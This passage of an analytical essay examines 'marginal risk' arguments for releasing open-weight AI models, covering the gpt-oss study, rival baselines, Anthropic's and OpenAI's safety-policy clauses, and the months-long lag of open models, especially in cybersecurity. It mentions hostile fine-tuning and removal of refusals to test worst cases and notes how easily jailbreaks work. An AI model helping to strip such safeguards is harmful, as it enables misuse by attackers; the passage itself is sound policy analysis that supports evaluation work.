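Steps 2 and 3 use a fixed baseline, a world without open models. OpenAI instead compared gpt-oss with the latest open models, a baseline that changes as new models are released. Its study also did much more on steps 1 and 4 than on steps 3 and 5. It measured in detail what the model could do, but not how well laboratories, suppliers of biological materials or network defenders could cope with it.

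### Objections and replies

If the reference point moves with each release, each developer can justify a new model by comparing it with the last one. DeepSeek R1 helped to justify gpt-oss, and gpt-oss can help to justify the next model. Small increases in risk accumulate, much as small differences do in a chain of drug trials, but released weights can't be withdrawn the way a bad drug can. The researchers who ran the gpt-oss study warn that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical capability levels without any obvious jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

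A ceiling such as High would stop the chain only for developers that adopt one and keep to it. A developer could object that its own restraint changes little if its rivals carry on. Even if this is true of each developer, the total risk would still rise, which is an argument for a limit that applies to all of them.

Another objection is that the tests may not have brought out the comparison models' full capabilities. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the worst case for rival open models because they gave hostile training only to gpt-oss. Suppose an older model scores 50% on a biology test as released and 58% after hostile training, while the new model scores 60% after the same training. Comparing 60% with 50% suggests that the release adds 10 points, but it adds only two when both models have had the training.

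For gpt-oss, then, the error makes the marginal risk look too large, which is the safer direction. But it also means the models already public may be more dangerous than their scores indicate. The researchers may have underestimated gpt-oss too, since they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try to restore the biology data they had filtered out. Underestimating it would weaken both comparisons.

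Test scores also don't measure how many people can use a model. The gpt-oss study treats scores as the only influence on marginal risk but notes that ease of use could matter. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models of 2026, is about 1.56 terabytes, and the recommended setup needs 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If a new model matched Kimi K3's scores but ran on a single chip, the scores would show no added risk, even though far more people could run it privately and remove its refusals.

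The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a release adds minimal risk if its abilities are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but argues that a comparison at release can't establish how much harm will follow. Later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections further, and stronger reasoning makes a model that is easy to jailbreak more useful to an attacker. It also finds that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools. It proposes setting triggers for re-evaluation, which can help protect against risks from the next release, but a developer can't recall a model it has already released, even if it learns something alarming.

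### Limits in company policies

Anthropic and OpenAI make mostly closed models, but both consider marginal risk in their safety decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

The current policy, version 3.4, sets extra conditions when Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is comparatively small. The Risk Report must then also cover:

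- how the abilities and safeguards of Anthropic's models compare with those of its competitors;
- how that comparison affected the decision;
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models in use or developing stronger ones;
- what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes board and Trust approval as necessary whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk. Version 3.4 of the policy is more lenient, and Anthropic decides what counts as a "major role".

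The policy also requires Anthropic to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total, which is useful because readers can see the level of risk as well as the increase. Two further commitments apply once models can automate AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one rival is careless.

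OpenAI's 2025 framework has a clause for the case where another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that field, after rigorously confirming what happened, but only if:

- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

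The third condition is weak if the rival's model is open-weight. Users can remove that model's safeguards, so almost any working filter would be more protective. The decision would then depend on the first condition, which OpenAI judges for itself. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the framework came out.

A less noticeable provision of the framework applies whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models from other companies that have crossed the same threshold. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to say publicly when this baseline influences the outcome. Marginal risk could therefore affect a decision without OpenAI ever using the more noticeable clause.

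These rules may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version among its items dated 7 October to 9 November.

### How far open models trail in 2026

The baseline that OpenAI used in August 2025 is long out of date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models are generally about four months behind closed ones. Mozilla calculated a gap of 4.4 months from METR's time horizons. Tom's Hardware, which reports both figures, notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief described its report as partly advocacy.

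Mozilla also estimates that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. But few of METR's tasks are long enough to measure the strongest models, so these rates are a weak basis for a forecast.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models take to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Because the lag varies this much between open models, a developer looking for a high baseline would choose Kimi.

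The lag also depends on the field. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch, that the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. A developer that cited the general four-month figure to justify releasing a model with strong hacking skills would overstate what attackers can already download.

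In August 2025 both of OpenAI's comparisons favoured release, but in cybersecurity they may now conflict. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Allowing for a lag of six to seven months, the best open models may have come close to that level by August or September. A new open model slightly better than GLM-5.3 would add little to what is public, but could still fail a requirement to stay below High. An index score can't confirm that open models are close to High, because OpenAI sets its levels by judging several kinds of evidence, and it applied High in February as a precaution.

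The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the closed frontier. A model a few months behind that frontier wouldn't qualify, however dangerous the frontier had become. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. If the lag of six to seven months holds, an open model could match it in March or April 2027, and the next developer could then argue that releasing another such model adds almost no risk.
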